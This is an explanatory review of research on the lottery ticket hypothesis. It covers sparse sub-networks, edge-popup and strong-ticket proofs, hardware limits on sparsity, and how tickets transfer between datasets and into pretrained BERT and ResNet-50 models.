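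The title overstates the results, since epoch 25 of 80 is far from random initialisation. When B started from step 0, reordering made almost no difference, with ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity reaching 88.6% accuracy with it and 88.5% without it. The method also needs a second fully trained dense network, although on CIFAR-10 the pairing can be found earlier in B's training. Adnan and colleagues say their aim was to understand tickets, not to save computation.

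Reordering the mask fixes the problem of getting the same network every time. Five networks trained from one ResNet-20 ticket averaged 91.2% accuracy, and combining their predictions raised this only to 91.4%. Five networks with reordered masks averaged just 89.4%, but their combined predictions reached 91.8% because the networks made different mistakes.

Some networks may need neither signs nor reordering. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 performed about as well with new weight values on the ticket's mask as with the ticket itself.

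### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

A mask that takes less compute to find is of little use if the sparse network runs no faster. The chips that train most neural networks get their speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers in parallel. If a layer has 16 weights in a 4 × 4 grid and pruning leaves one in each row and column, the chip still processes the whole grid, and 12 of its 16 multiplications produce zero.

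Software can store only the remaining weights, but it must also record their positions. If a weight and its position take 16 bits each, a layer that keeps 10% of its weights needs 20% of the original memory, and one that keeps 50% saves nothing. Looking up scattered weights is also slow, because processors read memory fastest in long consecutive runs. Sparse arithmetic therefore has to skip a great many zeros before it is faster than dense arithmetic.

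Removing whole units avoids the problem. A 4 × 4 grid that loses two rows becomes a 2 × 4 grid, which needs 8 multiplications on any machine. Early-bird tickets have this advantage. The drawback is a coarser choice of what to keep, and when Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned whole filters, the original starting values gave no benefit.

Some companies have designed chips to exploit sparsity. Frankle and colleagues mentioned Cerebras, Nvidia and Graphcore in 2020. In 2025, Adnan and colleagues still wrote that most current hardware cannot take advantage of scattered zeros, and Arora and Teuscher wrote that the savings from their own method depend on better hardware.

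### The dispute over practical value

Jeffares and van der Schaar count the lottery ticket hypothesis among the puzzles of deep learning that attract much research but seldom matter in practice. They object that the original procedure needs a trained dense network and is sensitive to training settings. They also argue that years of work on finding tickets before training have produced no practical method, and that even a successful one might bring no benefit on modern hardware. They quote Frankle, who said in a 2023 interview that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area. Frankle added that the original paper still held lessons for how to do science.

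They do credit the hypothesis with indirect benefits. They say it shaped the understanding of how sparsity affects training, which informed methods that prune during and after training. They also credit it with the intuition that a small subset of weights matters most, which appears in quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) and in fine-tuning methods that change only a few weights. These claims are hard to check. Han and colleagues had removed about 90% of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy three years before the hypothesis appeared, so the intuition didn't depend on winning tickets.

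Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, are more hopeful. They present tickets as a way to cut the memory and running time of large models, and describe efficiency and scale as open problems that many algorithms already try to address. On the computation needed for training, the evidence favours Jeffares and van der Schaar, since the methods that reach full accuracy still depend on dense training at some stage. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* acknowledges that repeated pruning takes too much computation to speed up training, but argues that it is still useful for showing how few weights and operations successful training might need.

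## What the results show about over-parameterised networks

Winning tickets can be evidence about how large networks learn even when they save no computation. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks train easily because they contain many candidate sub-networks, and SGD only has to find and train a good one. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how much a random network already contains before training, and on what a mask made at the end of training adds when it is applied to a network near the start of training.

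### Signs and untrained masks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, changed one step of the original procedure at a time, using Lenet on MNIST and the Conv networks on CIFAR-10. Choosing the mask by keeping the weights whose absolute value had grown most during training worked as well as keeping the largest weights, and slightly better in Conv-2 and Conv-4.

They then replaced the surviving weights' starting values in three ways: with new random draws, with the same values shuffled within each layer, and with a constant size equal to the standard deviation of the layer's original starting values. Each time, the sub-network trained worse than the ticket. When the replacements kept the original signs, all three versions trained much better, and the constants did as well as the original values. The signs of the starting values therefore mattered more than their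 exact sizes.

This helps to explain why Lenet tickets tolerated random noise. If starting values follow a normal distribution, noise with half their standard deviation flips the sign of about 15% of them. Noise with three times their standard deviation flips about 40%, compared with 50% for new random values. The finding may not extend to large networks, though. In Gadhikar and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments, the useful signs were those the weights had after training, which often differed from their original signs.

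Freezing pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero made the networks worse, except at very high sparsity. Zhou and colleagues suspected that most pruned weights had been shrinking during training anyway, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction. To test this, they froze a pruned weight at zero only if it had shrunk during training, and at its starting value otherwise. The resulting networks matched ordinary tickets at moderate sparsity and beat them at high sparsity. The opposite rule did worse than freezing every pruned weight at its starting value. They concluded that masking is itself a form of training.

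A mask alone can improve an untrained network, and Zhou and colleagues called masks that do this supermasks. An untrained Lenet classifies digits with about 10% accuracy, and applying the ordinary ticket mask raises this to nearly 40%. A stricter mask, which keeps only weights that were large at the end of training and had kept their initial sign, raises accuracy further.

They also trained the mask directly, using SGD to adjust each weight's probability of being kept while the weights stayed at their starting values. Scaling up each layer's remaining weights helped, for example by a factor of four when a quarter of the layer's weights remained. The table gives the best test accuracy for each kind of mask.

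| Network | Strict mask, original values | Strict mask, constants with original signs | Trained mask, scaled constants | Ordinary weight training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 79.3% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 | 22.3% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 | 23.7% | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Lenet with a trained mask did slightly better than Lenet with trained weights. The masked network was still trained, because gradient descent on labelled images adjusted one number for every weight in it.

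### Edge-popup

Drawing a new random mask at every step makes training noisy, because the program almost never sees the same sub-network twice. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues removed this randomness with an algorithm called edge-popup:

1. Give every weight a random value that never changes, and a separate positive score.
2. In each layer, use only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top half.
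3. Run some training examples through this sub-network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each unit's input sum.
4. Update the score of every weight, including those left out, by s ← s − α × G × Z × w. Here α is the learning rate, w the weight, Z the output of the unit it comes from and G the gradient at the unit it leads to.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the highest-scoring weights.

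Suppose a unit has three incoming weights, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.8, with scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the algorithm keeps the two with the highest scores. If every incoming signal is 1, the unit's input is 0.3. Suppose also that G is −0.5, which means the loss would fall if this input rose. With α = 0.5, each score changes by 0.25 × w, so the new scores are 1.05, 0.425 and 0.6. The third weight replaces the second, and the unit's input rises to 1.4. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current examples if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the sub-network stays fixed.

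On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. With ten weights, there are 252 ways to keep five and ten ways to keep one. Wider networks also gave better results, and in a sufficiently wide Conv-6, the best untrained sub-network was as accurate as the whole network after ordinary training.

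On ImageNet, which was harder, an untrained sub-network of Wide ResNet-50 equalled a trained ResNet-34. It kept 30% of the weights (20.6 million, against ResNet-34's 21.8 million) and reached 73.3% accuracy, while training all 69 million weights gives 78.1%. The distribution of the random values also matters a great deal. In ResNet-50, weights that all had the same size but random signs gave 68.6%, compared with 61.7% for normally distributed weights.

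Other tests have been less favourable. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) reports that edge-popup's average accuracy was noticeably below that of ordinary training on every dataset tested.

### Proofs that strong tickets exist

Ramanujan and colleagues gave a simple reason to expect a wide, untrained network to contain good sub-networks. If each of its S sub-networks has a tiny probability q of being good, the chance that none is good is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network widens and S becomes very large. This is only an intuition, because it treats the sub-networks as independent although they share weights.

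Malach and colleagues proved that, for any target network with l layers and weights of limited size, a random network with 2l layers and enough width almost certainly contains a sub-network whose output is within ε of the target's for every input of bounded size.

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. A route through a middle unit can imitate a connection with weight w* if the unit's two random weights multiply to almost w*. Because a unit turns negative sums into zero, each connection needs two routes, one for positive inputs and one for negative. For a target unit with d inputs, a randomly chosen middle unit works with probability of about ε/d, so the random network needs many times d/ε middle units. The finished sub-network has only about twice as many weights as the target, but the random network containing it is far larger.

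Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, found a much smaller construction by adding several random numbers together instead of searching for a single good one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the available random numbers are

0.82, −0.54, 0.29, −0.13 and 0.61.

The closest single number to the target of 0.37 is 0.29, which is off by 0.08. The sum 0.61 + 0.29 − 0.54 = 0.36 is off by only 0.01. A network adds weights in this way when several middle units connect the same input to the same output. Keeping three of the five routes and removing the other two gives an effective weight of 0.36.

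The gain comes from the number of subsets, which doubles with each added number. Five numbers have 32 subsets and 21 have about two million. A single random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of the target, so a 99% chance of success requires about 460 draws. Pensia and colleagues used about 21 numbers per weight for the same precision. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of draws needed to match the target with a single number, but adds only about three numbers to their method.

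For a target network of width d, the random network of Pensia and colleagues is therefore wider only by a factor proportional to log(dl/ε). The earlier proof needed a factor that grew with d⁴l². If the target has two layers of 500 units and ε is 0.01, log(dl/ε) is about 12 and d⁴l² is 250 billion, before constants. Pensia and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic factor is close to the smallest possible for networks with a fixed number of layers, since a smaller random network would have too few sub-networks to cover all the targets.

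Pensia and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST and rebuilt each of its 397,000 weights as a sum of selected random numbers. The copy kept the original's accuracy of 97.19%. Finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, even though ordinary training had already supplied the target weights. Malach and colleagues show that an algorithm that could always find the best sub-network efficiently could also train small networks optimally, which is computationally hard under standard assumptions. The theorems show that good sub-networks exist but don't give a practical way to find them.

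### Two extraction methods from 2026

Edge-popup requires choosing in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, argue that this choice is its main weakness. They tried many settings on a small network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with a target of 90% sparsity, and accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%.

The method gives each layer a second set of dummy scores, which belong to no weights, and ranks them together with the real weights' scores. If a layer has 1,000 weights, the program ranks 2,000 scores and keeps, say, the top half. Dummy scores in that half add no connections, so the layer can keep anywhere from zero to 1,000 real weights, and training determines how many.

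| Method | Requested sparsity | Actual sparsity | Accuracy without weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup | 90% | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 90% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| Double-scoring | 95% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

The accuracy gains at each requested sparsity are large, but double-scoring keeps more weights than requested. This is probably because the request applies to the doubled list, and 5% of that list has as many entries as 10% of the real weights. At an actual sparsity of 90%, the two methods are nearly equal (78.0% and 77.7%). When Christopherson and colleagues trimmed a double-scoring mask to exactly 90% sparsity, its accuracy fell to 70.2%, below edge-popup's 73.9% in the same experiment. The advantage of double-scoring is reliability, since it gave almost the same accuracy from run to run with no search over layer densities.

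Training the weights of the extracted sub-networks raised the double-scoring ticket's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.4%. The sub-networks selected by SNIP and GraSP also ended above 83%, although their accuracy had been near guessing level before weight training. In this small network, an untrained sub-network's accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how well it could learn.

*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaces the ranking with a gate on each weight. The gate's value is μ plus random noise, cut off below 0 and above 1, and it multiplies the frozen weight. SGD adjusts μ to lower the loss plus a penalty for the expected number of open gates. If μ is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gate is open about 66% of the time, so it adds about 0.66 to that expected number. After training, the program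 removes the noise and keeps the weights whose μ is above zero. These gates change smoothly, whereas edge-popup has to ignore the abrupt jump between "kept" and "removed" when it computes gradients.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Accuracy without weight training |
|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 45% | 96% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88% |
| ViT-base, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 76% |
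| Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% |

The last two are vision transformers, image networks built on the architecture behind most language models. For Wide ResNet-50, Tsayag and Lindenbaum cite an edge-popup result that reaches the same accuracy at only 50% sparsity. They call the loss of accuracy minimal, which understates it. A fully trained Swin-T reaches 87.3%, and the dense ResNet-50 that Liu, Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.5%, ten points above the untrained sub-network.

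### How a mask leads training back to a good solution

Ordinary tickets do train their weights, and for large networks the mask has to come from a fully trained network. The mask must therefore carry some information from the end of training that helps a network near the start. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied what this information is in ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

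In a network with three weights, the mask (1, 0, 1) confines training to the plane on which the second weight is zero. The trained network from the previous pruning round lies in a region of low error, which the new plane may or may not cross. Paul and colleagues tested this by checking for an error barrier between the final networks of successive rounds. At high sparsity, they found no barrier between two networks that both matched the dense network's accuracy. A barrier appeared at the sparsity where matching failed, and it appeared in every round when the weights were reset to their values from step 0 or from another step too early in training. They infer that the useful information in the mask is the location of a plane that crosses the previous solution's low-error region.

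Each round of pruning changes the solution slightly, and these changes accumulate. On ImageNet, each matching network was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest.

Training still has to reach that region from the rewound weights. Masking moves the starting point, and Paul and colleagues compared this change with a random one of the same length. In the rounds that produced matching networks, training reached the same region after either change. By a late enough rewinding step, the direction of a change that size no longer matters much.

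The same picture explains why pruning has to proceed in small steps. Removing weights moves the trained network a distance R away from its solution. In each direction i, let rᵢ be the distance the network can move before its error rises by more than a set amount. This is large in flat directions and small in steep ones. If D weights remain, the largest fraction f that a round can remove is roughly

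f = (1/D) × the sum over i of rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + R²).

Suppose half of the directions have r = 3, the other half have r = 0.5, and pruning moves the network a distance R = 1. The terms are 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55, so a round of pruning can remove up to 55% of the weights. If R is 2 instead, the limit is about 38%. As a network gets sparser, its low-error region becomes steeper and the limit falls.

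The formula predicted well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights, because small weights tend to lie along flat directions. Paul and colleagues adapted the fraction of weights pruned in each round and reached a sparsity in 7 rounds that normally takes 11.

On this view, retraining between rounds also serves to replace the small weights that pruning removed. Both kinds of rewinding produce new small weights, which the next round can remove without moving the network far. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces fewer, so the next round moves the network too far. This could plausibly account for the advantage of rewinding, which Renda and colleagues had measured but not explained.

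Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*. They gradually pruned a dense network while it trained, and called the result the pruning solution. They then took its mask, returned the weights to earlier values and trained the ticket. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST at 95% sparsity, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 80% sparsity.

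The LeNet-5 tickets started training at an average distance of 13.6 from the pruning solution, compared with 17.5 for randomly initialised copies, and finished more than three times closer to it than the copies did. The ResNet-50 tickets finished five times closer. There was no error barrier between a trained ticket and the pruning solution, but there was one between the pruning solution and a copy trained from random values. On ImageNet, the tickets' predictions were also more similar to the pruning solution's than the copies' were.

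| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, five networks each | Average accuracy | Accuracy of combined predictions | Images classified differently from the pruning solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 76.3% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, random start | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| Five dense networks, pruned separately | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

Combining the predictions of five tickets from one mask raised accuracy only slightly, while combining those of five separately pruned networks raised it by more than two points. Adnan and colleagues also found, years later, that tickets from one mask gain little from being combined. Evci and colleagues conclude that a ticket succeeds by relearning the pruning solution, and that its success may be due more to the pruning method than to the starting weights.

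The ResNet-50 result is weak evidence about initialisation, because those tickets started from weights that had already had some dense training. The LeNet-5 tickets started from the weights at step 0, so they are a better test, although their masks still came from the trained dense network.

### Do large networks train well because they hold more tickets?

For the conjecture to hold, good sub-networks must exist, the dense network must learn by training one of them, and it must learn less well when it contains fewer of them.

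The existence of a good sub-network does not explain why SGD arrives at it, because bad ones exist too. According to a theorem by Pensia and colleagues, a single random network almost certainly contains a close copy of every network of a given shape, including networks that classify photographs correctly and networks that have memorised random labels. Theorems of this kind also cannot show that SGD searches among sub-networks, because they involve no weight training.

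Two experiments on size support the conjecture more directly. Frankle and Carbin found that larger starting networks gave more accurate tickets with the same number of weights. Ramanujan and colleagues widened Conv-4 while keeping the number of weights in the sub-network fixed, and the untrained sub-networks became more accurate. Larger networks therefore contain better sub-networks, at least for a method that searches for them. But edge-popup searches explicitly, and iterative magnitude pruning chooses its mask after dense training, so neither result shows that ordinary SGD on a dense network works by selecting a sub-network.

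Bebchuk and Shavit's small network provides the closest thing to a direct observation of selection. To detect a group of four inputs, a unit needs positive effective weights on all four. With random signs, one unit in sixteen has this pattern by chance, and another four in sixteen are only one sign away. As the dense network trained, some of these near-matches became complete patterns and others disappeared, mostly in units that already carried several patterns. This looks like competition among candidates that were present from the start. But the layer had only 16 or 32 units in most experiments, and patterns could move to other units in retraining. The pattern therefore persisted rather than a particular set of weights, which is a looser idea than a winning ticket.

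Several results from larger networks count against the conjecture:

- Copies of ResNet-20 that start from identical weights end in different low-error regions if they see the training data in a different order. The starting weights therefore do not determine which solution SGD finds.
- Sub-networks of ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 reset to step 0 fall short of the dense network, although they should succeed if the dense network had merely trained a subset that was good from the beginning.
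- About half of ResNet-50's weights change sign during training, so training rewrites much of what initialisation provided.
- Trained tickets end up near the solution that supplied their mask, so their success may reflect what the dense network learned more than what it contained at the start.

Supporters of the conjecture can answer some of these objections. Different data orders may favour different tickets, and iterative magnitude pruning may miss tickets that exist at step 0, as work by Maene and colleagues suggests. But these answers make the conjecture hard to refute, because almost any dense solution that survives pruning could then count as a ticket that SGD had found. A fair test would identify the lucky weights before training, give only those new random values, and check whether the dense network then trains worse than after the same change to other weights. None of the experiments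 described here did this.

There are other explanations for why large networks train well, and some have supporting evidence. One is that extra weights help during training even if the final network does not need them. In the one-unit proof by Gadhikar and colleagues, for example, extra incoming weights let training get around an obstacle without needing a complete sub-network that was good from the start.

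Another explanation is that large networks have larger low-error regions, which training can reach from many starting points. This fits the measurements by Paul and colleagues, who found that the regions became steeper as weights were removed. On this view, tickets are a by-product of the regions' size, because many planes with some weights fixed at zero will cross a region that is broad enough.

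Part of the contrast between large and small networks may also come from how researchers set the sparse networks' starting weights. Standard starting weights are scaled for units with all their connections. If a unit keeps only 5 of its 100 incoming weights, its signal is too weak unless those weights start about 4.5 times larger. Evci and colleagues found that scaling each unit's starting weights to suit its own number of connections raised the ImageNet accuracy of a randomly started VGG-16 at 80% sparsity from 51.8% to 62.5%, compared with 69.3% for the dense network. Poor scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because the correction made no difference in ResNet-50, whose normalisation layers and shortcuts already keep signals at a workable size.

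Other, more mathematical work proves that gradient descent on extremely wide networks can learn many functions in a reasonable time. Malach and colleagues point out that researchers have compared the networks in these proofs to ones that train only their last layer on top of fixed random units, and that such a network needs an enormous number of units, or enormous weights, to imitate even a single ordinary unit. The theory explains why some very wide networks train successfully, but it does not cover everything ordinary networks can learn.

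These accounts, like the conjecture, mainly address why training reaches a low error on the examples it sees, not why the trained network also works on new ones. The network of Zhang and colleagues fitted true and random labels equally well, so the ease of fitting could not be used to predict which version would do well on the test images. One common proposal for why networks work on new examples is that SGD tends to settle on simpler solutions among the many that fit the data. That could be true whether or not the solution came from a winning ticket.

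## Moving a winning ticket to a new dataset or task

A ticket repays the search only after several uses, so it would be worth more if it also worked on new data. To find out whether one does, researchers search for a ticket on one dataset, the source, and train it on another, the target:

1. Run iterative magnitude pruning on the source, and keep the mask m and the early weights θₖ.
2. Replace the output layer, because it has one unit per class and the target may have a different number of classes. If 512 units feed the output layer, it has 5,120 weights for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 51,200 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The new layer starts from random values.
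3. Train the sub-network on the target with the mask fixed.
4. Train two comparisons at the same density: a ticket found on the target itself, and a random mask with random starting values.

A winning ticket carries over only a mask and weights from near the start of training, whereas ordinary transfer learning reuses features that took a full training run to learn.

### From one image dataset to another

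In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019) ran this test on VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They pruned 20% of the remaining weights in each of 30 rounds, leaving about 0.1% of the original weights, and rewound the surviving weights to their values from epoch 1, or epoch 3 for the two largest datasets. They repeated each experiment from six random starts.

"One ticket to win them all" first tested transfer on an easy case, two halves of CIFAR-10 with 25,000 images each. Winning tickets from one half worked well on the other. In ResNet-50, though, tickets from either half beat random ones only at extreme sparsity, and did worse when most of the weights remained.

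They then moved tickets between six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes). Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did nearly as well on every target dataset as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from small datasets transferred much less well. The number of classes also mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better, even to simple targets such as Fashion-MNIST.

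In one case, tickets found on other datasets did far better than tickets found on the target dataset. VGG-19 is so large for Fashion-MNIST that it overfits badly, and tickets found on Fashion-MNIST also overfit until pruning had removed many weights. Tickets from other datasets reached high accuracy even before many weights had been pruned.

VGG-19 could also be pruned further than ResNet-50. On the large datasets, ResNet-50's accuracy fell quickly once 5–10% of its weights remained, while VGG-19 lost only a little accuracy with 0.1% remaining.

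Tickets can also transfer between optimizers. Morcos and colleagues found VGG-19 tickets with SGD plus momentum and trained them with Adam, and also did the reverse. The transferred tickets performed about as well as tickets found and trained with the same optimizer, except, again, at low sparsity, where tickets moved from SGD to Adam did worse than random ones.

The random tickets in these experiments were a weak control. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the mask across the whole network, which also changes how many weights each layer keeps. In their CIFAR-10 tests, shuffling within each layer hurt accuracy somewhat, and shuffling across layers hurt it far more. Much of a transferred ticket's lead over a random one could therefore come from how many weights it keeps in each layer. The comparison with the target's own ticket avoids this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that tickets transfer.

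Reusing a ticket saves less computation than it first appears. Tickets found on ImageNet transfer best, but ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so each round of the search takes far more computation. A ticket also fits only the architecture it was found in. All six datasets are for image classification, so these experiments give no evidence about other kinds of task.

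### Tickets inside pretrained BERT

Pretrained models offer a more promising setting because people already reuse them for many tasks. The search is the same, except that θ₀ is now the pretrained weights instead of random ones. A winning ticket here is a mask that sets some of the pretrained weights to zero and leaves a network that can learn a task as well as the full model does. Finding one is not evidence about randomly initialised networks.

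Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, searched for such tickets in BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights that is pretrained to guess words hidden from a text. They ran the search on that pretraining objective, on the nine tasks of GLUE (a standard set of language tests) and on SQuAD, a question-answering test. Each round removed 10% of the remaining weights. The table gives the highest sparsity at which a task's own ticket came within one standard deviation of dense BERT. The last column gives the results for the mask found on the pretraining objective, at the same sparsity.

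| Task | Sparsity | Dense BERT | Task's own ticket | Random mask | Mask from pretraining objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 88.5 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 88.0 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 56.3 |
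| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 89.4 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 83.4 |
| RTE (a small test like MNLI) | 60% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 87.8 |

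All scores are out of 100. They are accuracies, except for STS-B and CoLA (correlations) and SQuAD (an overlap score). The highest sparsities depend on how far below dense BERT's average a ticket may score. When the ticket had to equal or beat that average, the highest sparsity fell on nine of the eleven tasks, for example from 90% to 70% for QQP and from 40% to 20% for SQuAD. The 90% sparsity for WNLI means little, since dense BERT itself scores below the roughly 56% accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

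Unlike ResNet-50 trained from scratch, BERT did not need its weights rewound to a point partway through training. Rewinding them to a later step of fine-tuning, rather than to their pretrained values, brought no notable gain and made some tickets worse. Pretraining seems to take the place of the short period of dense training that an image network needs. Replacing the MNLI ticket's pretrained weights with random values cut its accuracy to 61.0%.

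### Which BERT masks transfer

Chen and colleagues then moved masks between tasks, pruning every sub-network to 70% sparsity so that size would not affect the comparison. They counted a transfer as successful if the mask from another task did at least as well as the target task's own. This was rare among the downstream tasks. MNLI's mask transferred to four other tasks and SQuAD's to three, and both of these tasks have large training sets. WNLI's mask transferred to none. Masks did not transfer any better between similar kinds of task than between dissimilar ones.

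The mask from the pretraining objective succeeded on every task, so Chen and colleagues call it universal. At 70% sparsity, that only means it matches other masks of the same size, some of which are too sparse to match dense BERT. On CoLA it scored 46.7, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own mask and 54.5 for the dense model. At 50% sparsity, "universal" is closer to its usual meaning, because the mask came within about one point of dense BERT on every task except CoLA, where it was 2.9 points behind.

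The size of the pretraining dataset explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues cut the pretraining text to 8,576 examples, the same number as CoLA has, the resulting mask still beat CoLA's own mask by almost five points on CoLA. A more likely reason is that the pretraining objective produced the weights, so training on it again shows which of them the model relies on in general. Similarity between masks did not predict how well they transferred. The masks for the ordinary tasks shared more than 90% of their pruned weights but transferred poorly, while the mask that transferred best was the least like the others.

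*On the Existence of Universal Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz and colleagues, 2022) makes a theoretical case for universal tickets in random networks. It belongs to the same line of proofs as *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* (2022). The theorem of Pensia and colleagues doesn't meet the stronger requirement that one mask serve many tasks, because it allows a different mask for every target network.

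### Do BERT's masks matter at all?

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, appear to contradict the BERT results above. On the same nine GLUE tasks, they pruned either individual small weights or whole components, which were BERT's 144 attention heads (which combine information from different words) and its 12 fully connected blocks. They chose which components to remove by estimating how much the loss would change if each one were switched off. They stopped pruning when the score fell below 90% of the full model's.

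They called the part of the network that survived pruning "good" and compared it with a random part of the same size and a "bad" part made up mostly of what pruning had removed. They returned all three to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned them. When they had pruned individual weights, the good part did best and mostly matched the full model, followed by the random part, with the bad part well behind. When they had pruned whole components, random parts mostly did as well as good ones. Even the bad parts averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as two older kinds of language model (0.66 and 0.68) and well above always guessing the most common answer (0.42).

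The title "When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning" overstates the paper's results. A "bad" subnetwork that matches an older model still performs far worse than the full BERT, and most of these subnetworks kept more than half of the network. The two BERT studies agree when they mask individual weights, since the choice of weights mattered in both, but masking whole heads and blocks is much coarser.

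Prasanna and colleagues also found that the set of surviving heads changed with the random start of the output layer. Across five starts, the sets overlapped little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so many could be pruned with about equal success. This suggests that a mask may not show where BERT stores the knowledge for a task.

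### Pretrained image networks

Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) repeated their BERT study on images in *The Lottery Tickets Hypothesis for Supervised and Self-supervised Pre-training in Computer Vision*. They started from three pretrained versions of ResNet-50. One had learned from ImageNet's labels, and the other two, simCLR and MoCo, had learned without labels by comparing altered copies of the same pictures. They searched for sub-networks using each version's own pretraining task, then trained those sub-networks on other tasks. The table gives the highest sparsity at which each version's sub-networks matched the dense network.

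| Target task | Labels | simCLR | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| SVHN | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| VisDA2017 (computer-generated images) | 67.2% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Finding objects in photographs | 73.8% | 48.8% | 73.8% |
| Labelling each pixel | 48.8% | 36.0% | 83.2% |

The further the target is from classifying ordinary photographs, the more weights the sub-network generally needs. The object-finding row holds when ResNet-50 is used in a detector called YOLOv4, but in two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, almost none of the transferred sub-networks matched the dense network. Masks found directly on the object-finding task reached 93–98% sparsity, so a general mask keeps several times as many weights as a specialised one.

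Chen and colleagues also used masks found on CIFAR-100 to test how much it matters which weights a mask keeps. Replacing the mask with a random one, or even with one made up only of weights the search had removed, made little difference when ResNet-50 started from random or barely trained weights, but greatly hurt performance when it started from pretrained weights. Pretrained weights depend on each other, and a random mask breaks those dependencies.

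### When a sparse model loses to the dense one

In *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?*, Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (2021) compared moving a mask with pruning ResNet-50 on ImageNet and carrying over the trained sparse weights. They fine-tuned each sparse model on twelve datasets, keeping the pruned weights at zero.

At 90% sparsity, the best sparse models were more accurate than the dense network on a set of flower photographs (96.1% against 95.0%) and one of aircraft (84.9% against 83.6%), but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (84.4% against 85.6%) and on SUN397, a set of scenes (63.0% against 64.8%). These figures slightly overstate how well sparse models do, because each sparse result is the best of several pruning methods on that dataset. The most reliable methods gradually removed weights from an accurate dense network, training it further between removals.

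Iofinova and colleagues tested the lottery ticket method by applying masks that Chen and colleagues had shared to dense weights trained on ImageNet. The method was competitive at 80% sparsity, but at 90% and above its accuracy fell sharply on six of the twelve datasets. This doesn't contradict the table above, because Chen and colleagues had tested none of those six.

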